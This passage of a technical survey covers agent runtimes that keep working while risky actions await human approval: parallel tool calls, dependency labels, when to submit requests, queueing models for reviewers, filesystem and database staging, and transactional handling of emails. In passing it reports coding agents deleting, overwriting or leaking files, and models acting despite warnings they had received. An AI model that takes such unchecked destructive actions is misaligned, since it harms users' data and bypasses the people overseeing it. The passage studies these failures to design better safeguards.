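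The 1.40 speedup on SWE-bench Lite comes from the paper's introduction, but its detailed results give 1.44. Running each turn's calls in parallel without AsyncFC already gave a speedup of 1.21 on that benchmark.

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. But accuracy on SWE-bench Lite fell by 3.3 percentage points, or about ten tasks, and a test of this size cannot rule out a small real loss.

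The web-search test paired unrelated questions because the steps within one question mostly depend on each other, and the HotpotQA test did the same. Pairing created independent work that the original tests lacked, so the speedups apply to agents that have independent work to do. Some web-search pairs were too long for the model, which reduced the sample from 50 to 31. The gain on web search over an agent that made parallel calls was not statistically significant.

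In another test, Feng and colleagues varied each tool's delay. With short delays, most of the time saved came from the model writing while tools ran. This saving soon levelled off, and with longer delays most of the time saved came from running tools in parallel.

The web-search test used its tools' natural delays, the multi-turn tests added 5 or 10 seconds to each call, and the software test doubled the tools' running times. All these waits were far shorter than a typical hold, and no person approved or refused a call.

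### Consequences for a long hold

AsyncFC's behavior during a 30-minute hold therefore has to be inferred from its design. An agent could write a dependent call before the reviewer decides, but the runtime could not run it yet. For example, the agent might write the call that saves the recovery instructions, with a placeholder for the backup's identifier, and the runtime would run it as soon as the split finished. This would save only the seconds or minutes that the model takes to write the call. To save more time, the agent would have to run dependent steps in isolation, assuming that the reviewer will approve.

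The second inference is that one long hold could block every later call if the developer has not labelled the tools. AsyncFC treats an unlabelled call as if it touches everything, so all later calls have to wait for an unlabelled held action. Labelling only the held action is not enough. Suppose the split is labelled as touching the customer table, and the agent then calls an unlabelled tool. That call has to wait for the split, and every later call has to wait for it in turn, because it too might touch everything. With five-second delays this caution wastes little time, but here it would waste the whole half hour.

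This could easily happen to a coding agent. In the SWE-bench Lite test, the rules treated any run of Python or the test program pytest as touching every file, because a script can change anything. If the same rules covered the database, the unrelated tests in the running example would wait for the reviewer, and so would any documentation the agent tried to save after requesting those tests.

A fully labelled call can cause the same blockage if its path depends on the held action. For example, the agent may try to write to a folder whose name the split will return. The scheduler cannot determine what that call touches, so the call stays at the front of the queue and holds up everything behind it. A runtime built for long holds should let later calls pass when their labels show they are safe.

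A refusal would do further harm if the runtime treated it like a failed call. AsyncFC would cancel every call that depended on the refused action. Without labels, that would mean every call still waiting, including the harmless ones.

AsyncFC's placeholders also let the model treat a call as already complete. This works well when the real result is seconds away, but a held action needs a placeholder showing that the action has not run.

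### Missing and overcautious declarations

A runtime that assumes too few dependences can instead complete steps in the wrong order. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports tests of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, whose standard component starts all the calls from one turn at once. The model requested five steps in the right order, from creating a database and changing its layout to opening it to live traffic, but the runtime could complete them in a different order. The order never changed when every tool took equally long, so the fault came from differences in speed.

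If an action is held for 30 minutes and a step that depends on it takes seconds, the step will almost certainly run first unless something stops it. A missing label that rarely matters in ordinary use could therefore cause an error nearly every time the runtime holds the action.

Language models can write the labels, but not yet reliably enough to decide which steps must wait. Feng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label the BFCL tools and checked 1,812 pairs against labels written by people. The model labeled 92.5% of the pairs correctly, but it missed about a fifth of the real conflicts, and about a fifth of the conflicts it reported were not real. With these labels, AsyncFC was 1.22 times as fast as an agent making parallel calls, and both completed 68.0% of the tasks. The missed conflicts did no visible harm, perhaps because calls lasting five seconds seldom overlapped in a way that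 caused errors.

Developers disagree about which default is safer. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, runs tools in parallel unless a developer has marked them to run one at a time. Eleven tools are marked this way, and the other 34 only read information or can safely run twice. *MuninAI* argues that a forgotten mark soon shows up in testing as a duplicated or lost change, while a forgotten label under AsyncFC's default only slows the system, so nobody investigates.

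That argument is weaker for held actions. Developers often test without the hold, so the error may first appear on the live system. A needless 30-minute wait is also much easier to notice than a five-second one. AsyncFC's cautious default therefore seems better here, as long as developers label the tools an agent is likely to use during a hold.

Labels that are too broad can still waste time. According to *CoAgent* (2026), which deals with several agents working on the same system, most changes to material an agent has read do not affect its plan. For example, if another agent adds a line to a log file, an agent that scanned the file earlier can usually carry on. CoAgent lets the model decide whether a conflict matters. If the model wrongly dismissed a conflict during a hold, a dependent step would run against the old table, so this method suits steps that are easy to repeat.

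In the running example, narrow labels for the customer table and the documentation folder would be enough to let the agent write documentation during the hold. The unrelated tests also need a safeguard such as a sandbox, because labels cannot guarantee what a test script will do. The runtime could run the tests in a sandbox with no access to the live database and declare that they touch only the sandbox.

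## How much of the wait can be hidden, and when should the action be submitted?

Once the runtime knows which steps are independent, simple arithmetic gives the time they can save. Let H be the length of the hold and I the time the agent needs for its independent work. An agent that stops during the hold does the independent work afterwards, so the two together take H + I. An agent that works during the hold needs only the longer of the two times. The saving is the difference:

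saving = H + I − max(H, I) = min(H, I)

In words, the agent saves the length of the hold or the length of the independent work, whichever is smaller.

### One hold

In the running example, the agent can save 12 minutes by doing its 12 minutes of independent work during the 30-minute hold. This shortens the whole task, which also includes 10 minutes of preparation and 20 of dependent work, from 72 minutes to 60. The agent is still idle for the other 18 minutes of the hold.

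More independent work would save more time, but only up to the length of the hold. With 45 minutes of independent work, the task would take 105 minutes if the agent stopped during the hold and 75 if it kept working, a saving of 30. The agent would then be busy the whole time, so any further work would make the task longer without increasing the saving.

Working during a single hold can at most double the speed of a task, because the time saved is the shorter of the hold and the work done during it, which is at most half their sum. AsyncFC's bound has the same limit for a single chain of calls. The running example speeds up by only a factor of 1.2, because the preparation and the dependent work take the same time either way.

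When a person decides and the length of the hold varies, putting the average hold into the formula overstates the saving if some holds are shorter than the independent work. Suppose the reviewer answers after 5 minutes half the time and after 55 minutes the other half. The average hold is still 30 minutes, but the 12 minutes of independent work save only 5 minutes in the quick cases and 12 in the slow ones, or 8.5 on average.

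### When to send the request

The hold starts when the agent submits its request, so the order of the agent's work affects how long the task takes. If the agent writes the documentation and runs the unrelated tests before preparing the layout change, it submits the request at minute 22 and has nothing left to do during the hold. The task then takes 72 minutes, even though the runtime never blocked the agent.

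The agent can also split up its preparation. Suppose it needs 4 minutes to inspect the table and write the layout change, and another 6 to list every part of the application that uses the table. It needs the list to adapt the application, but not to request the change. If it submits the request at minute 4 and makes the list during the hold, the decision comes at minute 34 and the task ends at minute 54.

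| Order of work | Request | Decision | Idle time | End of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops at the hold | Minute 10 | Minute 40 | 30 minutes | Minute 72 |
| Independent work before the request | Minute 22 | Minute 52 | 30 minutes | Minute 72 |
| Independent work during the hold | Minute 10 | Minute 40 | 18 minutes | Minute 60 |
| Early request, remaining work during the hold | Minute 4 | Minute 34 | 12 minutes | Minute 54 |

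The agent does 42 minutes of work in every row, so the task takes 42 minutes plus any idle time. As long as the agent runs out of work before the decision arrives, submitting the request a minute sooner ends the task a minute sooner.

An early request can turn out to be wrong. While listing the parts of the application that use the table, the agent may find a payroll report that needs the old column, so the change should keep that column. The agent then has to withdraw its request and submit a new one. If the hold is a fixed timer, this takes no longer than waiting to submit. A new request at minute 10 starts a new 30-minute hold, and the task ends at minute 60.

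Submitting too early can be worse if a person decides. The reviewer may have spent time on the abandoned version, or may have approved it at minute 6, before the agent found the payroll report. The agent should therefore submit the request once its remaining preparation could not change the action or show that it is a mistake. In the running example, that means checking for uses of the old column before submitting, unless the change keeps the column.

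*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 language models recognised when they should not act. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, some models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. If the cancellation were held, an agent could look for seats during the wait and withdraw the request if there were none.

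But withdrawal helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. In some of the tasks, the reason not to act appeared only in the results of the agent's own tool calls. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the model had already received the warning and went ahead anyway. Newer models have replaced the 17 tested, so the rate may be lower today. Looking for a seat takes seconds, though, so the agent loses almost nothing by looking before it submits the cancellation.

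### Several holds

Holds on unrelated actions can overlap. Suppose the agent must also change who can read a storage folder, and that change has its own 30-minute hold. If the agent submits both requests together, both holds end after 30 minutes, instead of the 60 it would take to wait out the first hold before submitting the second request.

The holds cannot overlap if the agent needs the result of one action to write the request for the other. For example, after splitting the column of names, the agent may have to compare the new columns with the old one before it can ask to delete the old one. The two holds then take 60 minutes in total, which doubles the agent's waiting time without giving it any more independent work to do.

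Sometimes two actions must run in order, but their holds can still overlap. If the agent can write both requests in advance, the runtime can hold them at the same time and run the deletion after the split. This saves 30 minutes, but the reviewer has to approve the deletion without seeing whether the split worked. That risk isn't worth taking when the deletion destroys the original data.

### When the risky action comes last

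If the held action is the last step of a task, I is zero and so is the saving. This may be common. In the framework Liu and colleagues use, a task's critical actions are "consequential, typically terminal tool calls", such as sending an email, deleting a file or submitting a form. Agents usually gather and check information before making the change the user asked for.

The tasks in the benchmark are also short. The planned solutions have a median of three tool calls, and the tasks that change something require 1.2 critical actions on average. An agent that looks up a record, checks it and sends an email has nothing left to do while the email is held.

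This is weak evidence about longer jobs. Liu and colleagues define critical actions this way but do not measure how often they come last in real use. They also generated the tasks automatically to test restraint. An agent that restructures a login module over dozens of calls will probably have more work left after a risky step.

When the risky action does come last, an agent with several tasks can start the next one during the hold. Suppose it has two customer notices to write, each taking 25 minutes, and the runtime holds each for 30 minutes before sending it. The agent finishes after 110 minutes if it stops at each hold, but after 80 if it writes the second notice while the first is on hold. The recipient of the first notice gets it at minute 55 either way.

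### How much independent work do real tasks contain?

How much of the wait can be hidden depends on how much work the agent can do that doesn't rely on the held action, and direct measurements for held actions are lacking. The closest figures come from research on slow tools. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts an agent's next tool call while the model is still reasoning and starts the tool early. If the model then makes exactly that call, part of the wait has already passed.

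They measured how much of the total running time their agents spent waiting for tools:

| Benchmark | Tools | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | Business databases with simulated delays | 16% |
| GAIA | Live web search | 19% |
| BrowseComp | Web search and page browsing | 37% |

These shares limit how much any method of hiding the wait can speed up an agent. If waiting takes up a fraction f of the time, hiding all of it makes the agent 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is 1.58 times for BrowseComp.

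Bai and colleagues also report that only 15 to 25% of the tool calls in GAIA and SWE-bench could run in parallel with the call before them. In the running example, the agent has 32 minutes of work left when it submits the request at minute 10. If 15 to 25% of that work were independent, it could fill about 5 to 8 minutes of the hold. The example assumes 12.

That estimate is rough for several reasons. It comes from comparing each call only with the one immediately before it, while an agent facing a 30-minute hold can look much further ahead for work. It also counts calls rather than minutes, and one unrelated test run can last longer than twenty file searches. Many ordinary calls are searches and file reads, whereas a held action usually changes something that later steps may rely on. Bai and colleagues also give the figure as background to their system, not as a result of their experiments.

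Their more detailed measurements of overlap show that an average wait can be misleading. On BrowseComp, tools took an average of 8.92 seconds, but when the software guessed correctly, it hid an average of only 1.03 seconds. In 83% of turns the tool took less than two seconds, so there was little to hide. A few very long waits raised the average, and most of each long wait came after the model had finished reasoning and had nothing else to do.

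SPORK also offers evidence on the risk of submitting too early. On GAIA, Qwen3-32B predicted the exact inputs of its next tool call only 7.6% of the time at the start of its reasoning, rising to 61.0% four-fifths of the way through and 97.5% at the end. A wrong guess does more harm with an approval request than with a web search, because it wastes a reviewer's attention rather than just a search. SPORK starts only read-only tools early, and the reasoning it overlaps lasts between 2 and 20 seconds, so using it to submit held actions would save almost no time on a 30-minute hold.

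Bai and colleagues point out that waiting takes up a larger share of the time as language models get faster. Faster models also reduce the time an agent saves by working during a hold. If the agent in the running example worked ten times as fast, its independent work would take 1.2 minutes. The task would last 34.2 minutes if the agent stopped at the hold and 33 if it kept working, and the hold would account for almost all of that time.

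### A model of when to ask

The discussion so far has ignored the demands on the reviewer's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes such demands in a mathematical model of agents that need information from a person. The model covers questions, not approvals, but the agents face a similar choice about when to interrupt someone.

In their example, a purchasing manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. An agent must choose a supplier but has no information on the longest delivery time the manager would accept. Its independent work is extracting prices and calculating costs, which it can do without that information. The task ends when the agent has done this work and has the missing information.

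Time passes in equal periods. In each period, an agent can either do one unit of independent work or search old records for information it is missing. The records contain that information with probability p. The agent can also submit a question to its manager, which stays pending while the agent works or searches. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. If a search finds the information before the manager answers, the agent withdraws its question.

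The aim is to minimise the expected total of four costs: w for each period a task remains unfinished, c for each search, κ for each question submitted and η for each answer the manager gives.

One might expect an agent with other work to be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. They compare two agents that differ only in that one has a unit of independent work left and the other has none. A single search settles whether the records contain the information. The agents should behave differently if p is greater than c/η and lies between these two values:

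θ₀ = (w + ac) / (κ + w + aη)

θ₁ = (w + ac) / (κ + (1 − a)w + aη)

In that range, the agent with independent work should ask at once, and the agent without it should search first and ask only if the search fails.

For example, let w, κ and η all equal 1, with c = 0.1 and a = 0.5. The range then runs from 0.42 to 0.525. At p = 0.5, the equations give these expected costs:

| Agent | Search first | Ask at once |
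|---|---|---|
| No independent work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of independent work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

A search uses time the agent would otherwise waste, unless the agent has other work to do. In that case the search delays the work, whereas the manager can answer a question while the agent keeps working.

The manager is also more likely to have to answer when the agent has independent work, with the probability rising from 0.5 to 0.75. Without independent work, the agent asks only when its search fails, which has probability 0.5. With independent work, it gets an immediate answer with probability 0.5. Otherwise it searches, and half of those searches fail, which adds 0.25.

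### The value of withdrawing a question

That result depends on the agent being free to keep searching after it asks. Wang and colleagues also analyse a version in which an agent that has asked must wait for the answer, though it may continue its independent work. With the same numbers, the agent with one unit of work should then search first, at an expected cost of 3.60. If withdrawal is allowed, it should ask at once, which lowers the expected cost to 3.55.

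The total cost changes little because the gains and losses almost cancel. The task finishes 0.75 periods sooner on average, in 1.75 periods instead of 2.5, and the agent saves 0.05 on searches. But the agent spends 0.50 more on submitting questions, and the manager spends 0.25 more on answering them. Valuing the manager's time slightly more highly would reverse the conclusion.

The pattern also appears when agents can search repeatedly and have more work. Adding one unit of independent work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting and increased the number of answers in 19 to 40% of them. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time.

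### From questions to approvals

An agent cannot find an approval by searching old records, and one that approved its own action would defeat the hold. The closest case in the model is one where no search can succeed and only the person can resolve the request. Wang and colleagues give a formula for it. An agent with x periods of independent work that submits its request at once takes, on average,

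x + (1 − a)^x / a

periods to finish the work and receive the answer. An agent that stopped for the answer before doing the work would take x + 1/a. The average saving is therefore (1 − (1 − a)^x)/a periods, which is the average of min(H, I) when the length of the hold varies in this way.

In the running example, suppose the reviewer has a 20% chance of answering in each six-minute period, so the average hold is again 30 minutes. The independent work takes two periods. The formula gives a saving of 1.8 periods, or 10.8 minutes, slightly less than the 12 minutes saved with a fixed timer.

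In this case a single agent has no reason to delay a finished request, because it will need the person's answer anyway and submitting later saves nothing. The trade-off between searching and asking applies again if the agent might find a safe alternative to the risky action. For instance, an agent planning to run a heavy query on a live database might find a recent copy to use instead. By the logic of the model, an agent with other work should submit the request and then look for the copy if the reviewer doesn't respond, while an agent with nothing else to do may do better to look first.

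Withdrawal is useful here too, because once an agent finds the copy, it no longer needs the live query. A withdrawn query must not run later, so the runtime must handle approval and withdrawal arriving at almost the same moment.

Other parts of the model fit approvals less well. In the model, every answer is correct and lets the task finish, but a reviewer can refuse an action and leave the agent with a different problem. Every answer also takes one period, although telling an agent which delivery time is acceptable takes seconds and checking a database change may take twenty minutes. The parameter η accounts for the time a person spends on each answer, but the model leaves out that people may review less carefully as requests pile up. The model's argument for asking more often is therefore weaker for approvals than for questions.

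### Several agents and one reviewer

When several agents share a reviewer, each request can delay the others. Holds that end on a timer avoid this because 12 timers can run at once. However, a person who wants to check every action before its timer runs out still has limited time.

Wang and colleagues show how waiting until the last moment to submit questions can overload the person. They consider 12 tasks, each with nine periods of independent work and a question that only the person can answer. The person is always available but answers only one question per period. If the agents submit their questions from the start, the person answers nine of them while the agents are still working. Nine tasks finish in period 9 and the other three in periods 10, 11 and 12, so the finishing times add up to 114.

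A scheduling rule that postpones questions whenever asking now and asking later look equally good does much worse. It compares tasks two at a time, and any two questions can wait until the work is nearly done, so the person gets the first question in period 8, when there is no longer time to answer all 12. The last task finishes in period 19, and the finishing times add up to 163, about 43% more. For approvals, this is a strong reason to submit each request as soon as it is final, even if the agent has hours of other work.

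The order in which the reviewer takes requests also matters. If every agent has run out of independent work and only the reviewer can help, the best order is from most to least urgent. Suppose the reviewer is available half the time, and each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the total penalty.

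When some agents still have work to do, the best order of review depends on more than urgency. An urgent task whose agent has ten periods of work left loses nothing if the reviewer first spends one period on an idle agent with a less urgent task. An approval queue should therefore show each task's deadline, whether its agent is idle, and roughly how much independent work the agent has left.

When agents may be able to answer their own questions, no score based on each task alone always gives the right order for a person to help them. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the agent on an urgent task has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, and the agent on a less urgent task has a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should help the urgent one first. Adding a minor task that only the person can help with reverses that order. The agent on the urgent task should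 now search the records itself, because it will probably succeed and leave the person free for the other two tasks.

To handle such cases, Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share a person. The difference measures how much two tasks interfere with each other, and the policy adds up these differences to decide what every agent should do next.

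Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was 0.07% above the best possible. Its cost was 18 to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. In a separate test of 180 groups where no search could succeed, which more closely matches approvals, the policy found the best possible plan in 175 groups, and its cost was at most 6% above the best possible.

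Much of the benefit comes from accounting for the other agents, and it grows with the number of agents. Compared with a version that ignored competition for the person's time, the full policy saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. The simulated agents could search for answers themselves, and the policy saved money largely by making them search more and ask less. Agents that need approvals can ask less only if they have safe alternatives to the risky action.

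Wang and colleagues also ran the policy with real language-model agents, using GPT-6.1 Sol for four purchasing tasks at a time and a script in place of the manager. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less than the version that ignored competition, though results varied widely among the ten groups tested. When the manager was always available, the policy saved between zero and 2%. A team whose reviewer answers within seconds therefore has little to gain from elaborate scheduling.

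The model also treats the person's availability in each period as an independent chance event. Wang and colleagues note that real reviewers often answer several requests in one session. The best time to submit a request then depends on when the next session starts. If the reviewer opens the queue at two o'clock, a request submitted at 1:50 gains nothing over one submitted at 1:58, but a request submitted just after the session ends may wait until the next day.

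## How are an agent's changes kept back until they are committed?

In the running example, the agent runs out of independent work at minute 22 because every remaining step needs the new table layout. Staging the change in a copy of the table can give the agent that layout early, so that the hold applies only to the commit.

A runtime can keep an agent's changes in a copy of the files and databases it controls until they are committed. It can't copy someone else's system, such as a hotel's booking system or a customer's inbox, so it has to either delay an action there or carry it out at once and be ready to compensate for its effects.

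### Staging files with YoloFS

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that keeps an agent's changes apart from the user's real files. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores files and finds them by name. YoloFS is named after "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent run without approvals.

They first studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a working attack. In 44% of them the agent overwrote files, in 39% it deleted them, and in 17% it leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, full recovery was impossible in 40% of cases. People probably report dramatic failures more often than minor ones, so these figures are a poor measure of how often agents do damage. But most of the harm was to the contents of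 files, which staging can protect.

Every file operation in the agent's commands passes through YoloFS, whichever program makes the request. When a program opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and the program changes the copy. A list in memory, called the override tree, records that the file's name now leads to the copy. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks the name as empty. If the agent renames a file, YoloFS points the new name at the old contents, so even a large file doesn't have to be copied.

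When the agent reads a file or lists a folder, YoloFS checks the override tree first and falls back on the real files, so the agent sees its own changes. If it edits a settings file and then runs the tests, the tests use the new settings, even though the user's own file hasn't changed. Steps that depend on a staged file can therefore run without waiting for the commit.

YoloFS also adds each change to a journal. After the agent finishes, a separate program replays the journal, compares the outcome with the real files and shows the user the net changes, so a file the agent created and later deleted does not appear. The user can then commit the changes, abort them or leave them staged for later. If the user commits, the program puts the staged files in place and carries out the deletions and renames. If the user aborts, YoloFS discards the staged copies and the journal, leaving the real files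 unchanged. The agent cannot commit or abort.

The journal and the copies are on disk and survive a crash, so a review can wait until the next day. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files took only about 3.5 seconds.

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. It can also undo this, because the journal keeps the abandoned steps.

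Staging can't protect a secret such as a password from being read, because a read can't be undone. When a program tries to open a file that the user's rules protect, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. This protects the secret, but it is an ordinary blocking hold, so the agent has to wait.

YoloFS stages only changes to files. If a command updates a remote database or sends an email, the effect is immediate and an abort does not reverse it.

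### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a tool that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted source files. They ran Claude Code on each project with and without YoloFS, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. In the other, it inspected the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored an earlier snapshot in 8 projects, without being told to look for harmful changes.

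In the remaining three, the agent saw the changes but thought they were part of the job. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a release. The changes were still staged, so the user could reject them. How well this protects the user depends on their review, which the test did not include. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

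A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Zhong and colleagues counted every time the agent had to wait for the user to act.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interactions from 0.8 per task to none for files inside the project folder. For files outside it, they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9 because YoloFS still asked for permission.

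These counts leave out the review before the commit, because the agent can continue without it. YoloFS moves some of the user's work to the end of the session, where one review can cover many changes. Codex needed equally few interactions without staging, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks only when a command has to run outside it. A script answered all the requests, so the test does not show how much waiting time either method would save with a real reviewer.

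### When the agent searches a copy

An agent that works with documents often searches text that other software has extracted from the files. If the agent corrects a figure in a budget spreadsheet, a search may still return the old figure, and the agent may use it in a report.

*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) handles this by labelling each piece of extracted text with a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the source file. After the agent changes files, the software recomputes the hashes and marks any text whose hash no longer matches as stale until it has processed the new version. The agent can still open the edited spreadsheet in the meantime, because only the searchable text is out of date. As in YoloFS, a journal records the staged edits, and the system later promotes them to the accepted files or rolls them back.

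The same problem can arise with any staged change. If one tool reads the staged version and another reads the real one, the agent may combine facts from two states. A developer needs to check which version each tool reads before letting an agent keep working during a hold.

### Branches of databases and code

Databases can stage changes on a branch, a copy that starts with its parent's data and then changes separately. According to Databricks' *Branches*, a new branch in Lakebase, the company's database service, shares its parent's stored data, and Lakebase stores new data only when something changes, a technique called copy-on-write. A large database therefore takes no longer to branch than a small one, and creating the branch does not slow down production. If an agent changes 1 GB of a 100 GB database on a temporary branch, the customer pays to store about 1 GB.

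In the running example, the runtime could create a branch at minute 10 and split the column there while the reviewer considers the same change to production. The agent could then adapt the application and test it against the branch. If the reviewer refuses, the runtime deletes the branch and production remains unchanged.

Committing takes more work because Lakebase can reset a branch to match its parent but has no command for moving a branch's changes into the parent. Databricks tells developers to run the tested layout change on production with a migration tool, a program that applies prepared changes to a database. The commit therefore runs the change a second time, on data that customers may have added to since the first run. If the agent corrected ten unusual names by hand on the branch, those corrections don't reach production unless the agent also writes them into the prepared change.

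Dolt, another database, stores all its data as a history of saved versions, so a user can compare any two versions and merge one branch into another, according to DoltHub's *Version Control Features*. A merge can fail when the branches contain conflicting changes. DoltHub's *Dolt for Beginners* (2025) advises a beginner who meets a conflict to stop and ask someone more senior. An agent should stop too, because resolving the conflict could produce a result that the reviewer never saw.

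Neon's *Branch your backend* suggests creating a branch for each task given to an AI agent and deleting it afterwards. Besides the database, a Neon branch can contain the application's user accounts, stored files and server functions, which lets the agent test more of the application during a hold. But the branches share one prepaid balance for calls to AI models, so tests that call a model spend real money.

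A branch copied from production data may also contain real customers' email addresses, and an application under test could send them messages. The runtime has to block outgoing email separately, because the branch stages only changes to its own data.

Programmers have long staged code in a similar way with Git, a system that records versions of files. An agent saves its work on a branch and opens a pull request, a request to merge the branch into the main code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* documents this for GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on code stored with GitHub. Once a developer allows the agent to open pull requests, it can also create branches, save versions and merge them in its own working copy. In Git, saving a version is called a "commit", but the main code changes only when someone merges the pull request.

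An agent can keep working on a code branch for as long as the review takes, because it can run the changed program from the branch. Branches work poorly for staging changes to anything else on a computer. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git does not track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which often include sensitive ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

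BranchFS, a filesystem presented in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), extends branches to all the files in an agent's workspace. An agent can try several solutions in parallel, each on its own branch. Once one branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others. When Zhong and colleagues tested it, BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

### Effects outside the runtime's control

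None of these methods can stage an external effect such as an email. *Cordon* likewise rolls back only local changes, and it delays, audits or compensates for external effects. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that handles local changes and external effects together.

Atomix groups an agent's tool calls into transactions. A transaction contains the effects that should become final together, usually those from one phase of the agent's work. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies what a call reads, what it may change and which of three classes its effect belongs to.

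| Class | Examples | At the call | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database writes, refundable bookings | Runs the call and returns the real result | Accepts the effect as final | Compensates for the effect |
| Bufferable | Writes to local files | Stores the call and returns a staged acknowledgement | Runs the call | Discards the call |
| Irreversible-gated | Emails, money transfers | Holds the call and returns a queued acknowledgement | Runs the call | Discards the call |

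Atomix uses "reversible" loosely. The class includes purchases that the agent can cancel only by paying a fee, which other classifications call compensable.

In the paper's main example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car for a holiday, then emails a confirmation to the traveller. Atomix treats the reservations as reversible, so it makes them immediately and gives the agent the real confirmations. Because the email is irreversible, Atomix holds it in the adapter and returns a queued acknowledgement as a placeholder so the agent can continue.

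If everything succeeds, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations, starting with those that depend on others. The traveller never receives a false confirmation, though the hotel may charge a cancellation fee.

The reservations are real, so the agent can use their details in later steps, such as writing the email. But they were not held back, and the hotel has seen a booking that may not last. The email is held back, so the agent gets only an acknowledgement. If a reviewer had to approve the hotel booking first, the adapter would have to hold that call too. The agent would then have no hotel confirmation to put in the email, and would have to use a placeholder or wait.

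### Sealing and the commit rule

Atomix needs a complete record of what a transaction has read and may change before it can decide whether to commit. Once every call in the transaction has returned, recorded its effect or been cancelled, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) seals the transaction so that nothing more can be added. If a tool reports another effect after that, Atomix rejects it and aborts the whole transaction.

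A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Atomix numbers their work in order and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource, such as a hotel reservation. The frontier shows how far earlier work on that resource has finished. A transaction T can commit only if

F(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T)

Here R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or may change, e(T) is the highest number attached to T's reads and effects, and F(r) is the frontier of resource r. The orchestrator may move F(r) up to a number n only after every transaction that touches r and has a number lower than n has committed or aborted.

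Suppose transaction 7 cancels a hotel reservation and transaction 8 changes its dates. The reservation's frontier can't reach 8 until transaction 7 has finished, so transaction 8 waits. If transaction 7 commits, the reservation no longer matches what the second agent read, so Atomix aborts transaction 8 and retries it from the current state. A transaction that concerns only a rental car can commit in the meantime.

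The rule depends on the orchestrator moving the frontiers correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the orchestrator move them too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order. When it never moved them, all 200 waited indefinitely.

Atomix does not itself check whether an action should be taken. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions, then stopped all 22 once the developers added a check that runs just before the commit. A reviewer's approval could be part of that check. But a failed check aborts the transaction, so if the runtime requested the commit while approval was still pending, the effect would be the same as a refusal. The runtime should therefore request the commit only after the reviewer has answered.

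A long hold would also delay other work. While one transaction waits 30 minutes for a reviewer, no later transaction that touches the same resources can commit, and any that has read something the first one then changes must start again. Unrelated transactions can continue, a large advantage over a single lock on everything. With 64 simulated agents working on unrelated orders, such a lock made each task wait 2.4 seconds on average, while Atomix caused no waiting. During a reviewer's hold, a single lock would stop every agent until the hold ended.

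### Results for held emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether emails escaped from transactions that should not have committed. They used five situations:

- a tool failed;
- the agent had chosen a different plan;
- data that the agent had read was out of date;
- the final check rejected the transaction;
- time ran out.

Each method was tested 100 times in each situation, for a total of 500 emails per method that should not be sent. Another 500 emails were valid, and every method sent all of them.

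| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved state | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Compensation alone fails because nobody can take back an email that has arrived. Restarting from a saved state restores the agent's own records but leaves the email in the recipient's inbox. Two older transaction methods also sent no invalid emails, after the researchers had written special code to hold emails back. That code took about 30 lines per tool for one method and 50 for the other, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

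Each method sent the invalid email in either all 100 runs of a situation or none, so the test amounts to five cases repeated many times. The situation closest to a reviewer's refusal is the rejected final check, where only the agent without transactions sent the emails. Atomix's advantage over compensation came from the other four situations. These also matter during a hold, because a task can fail or run out of time while an email is waiting.

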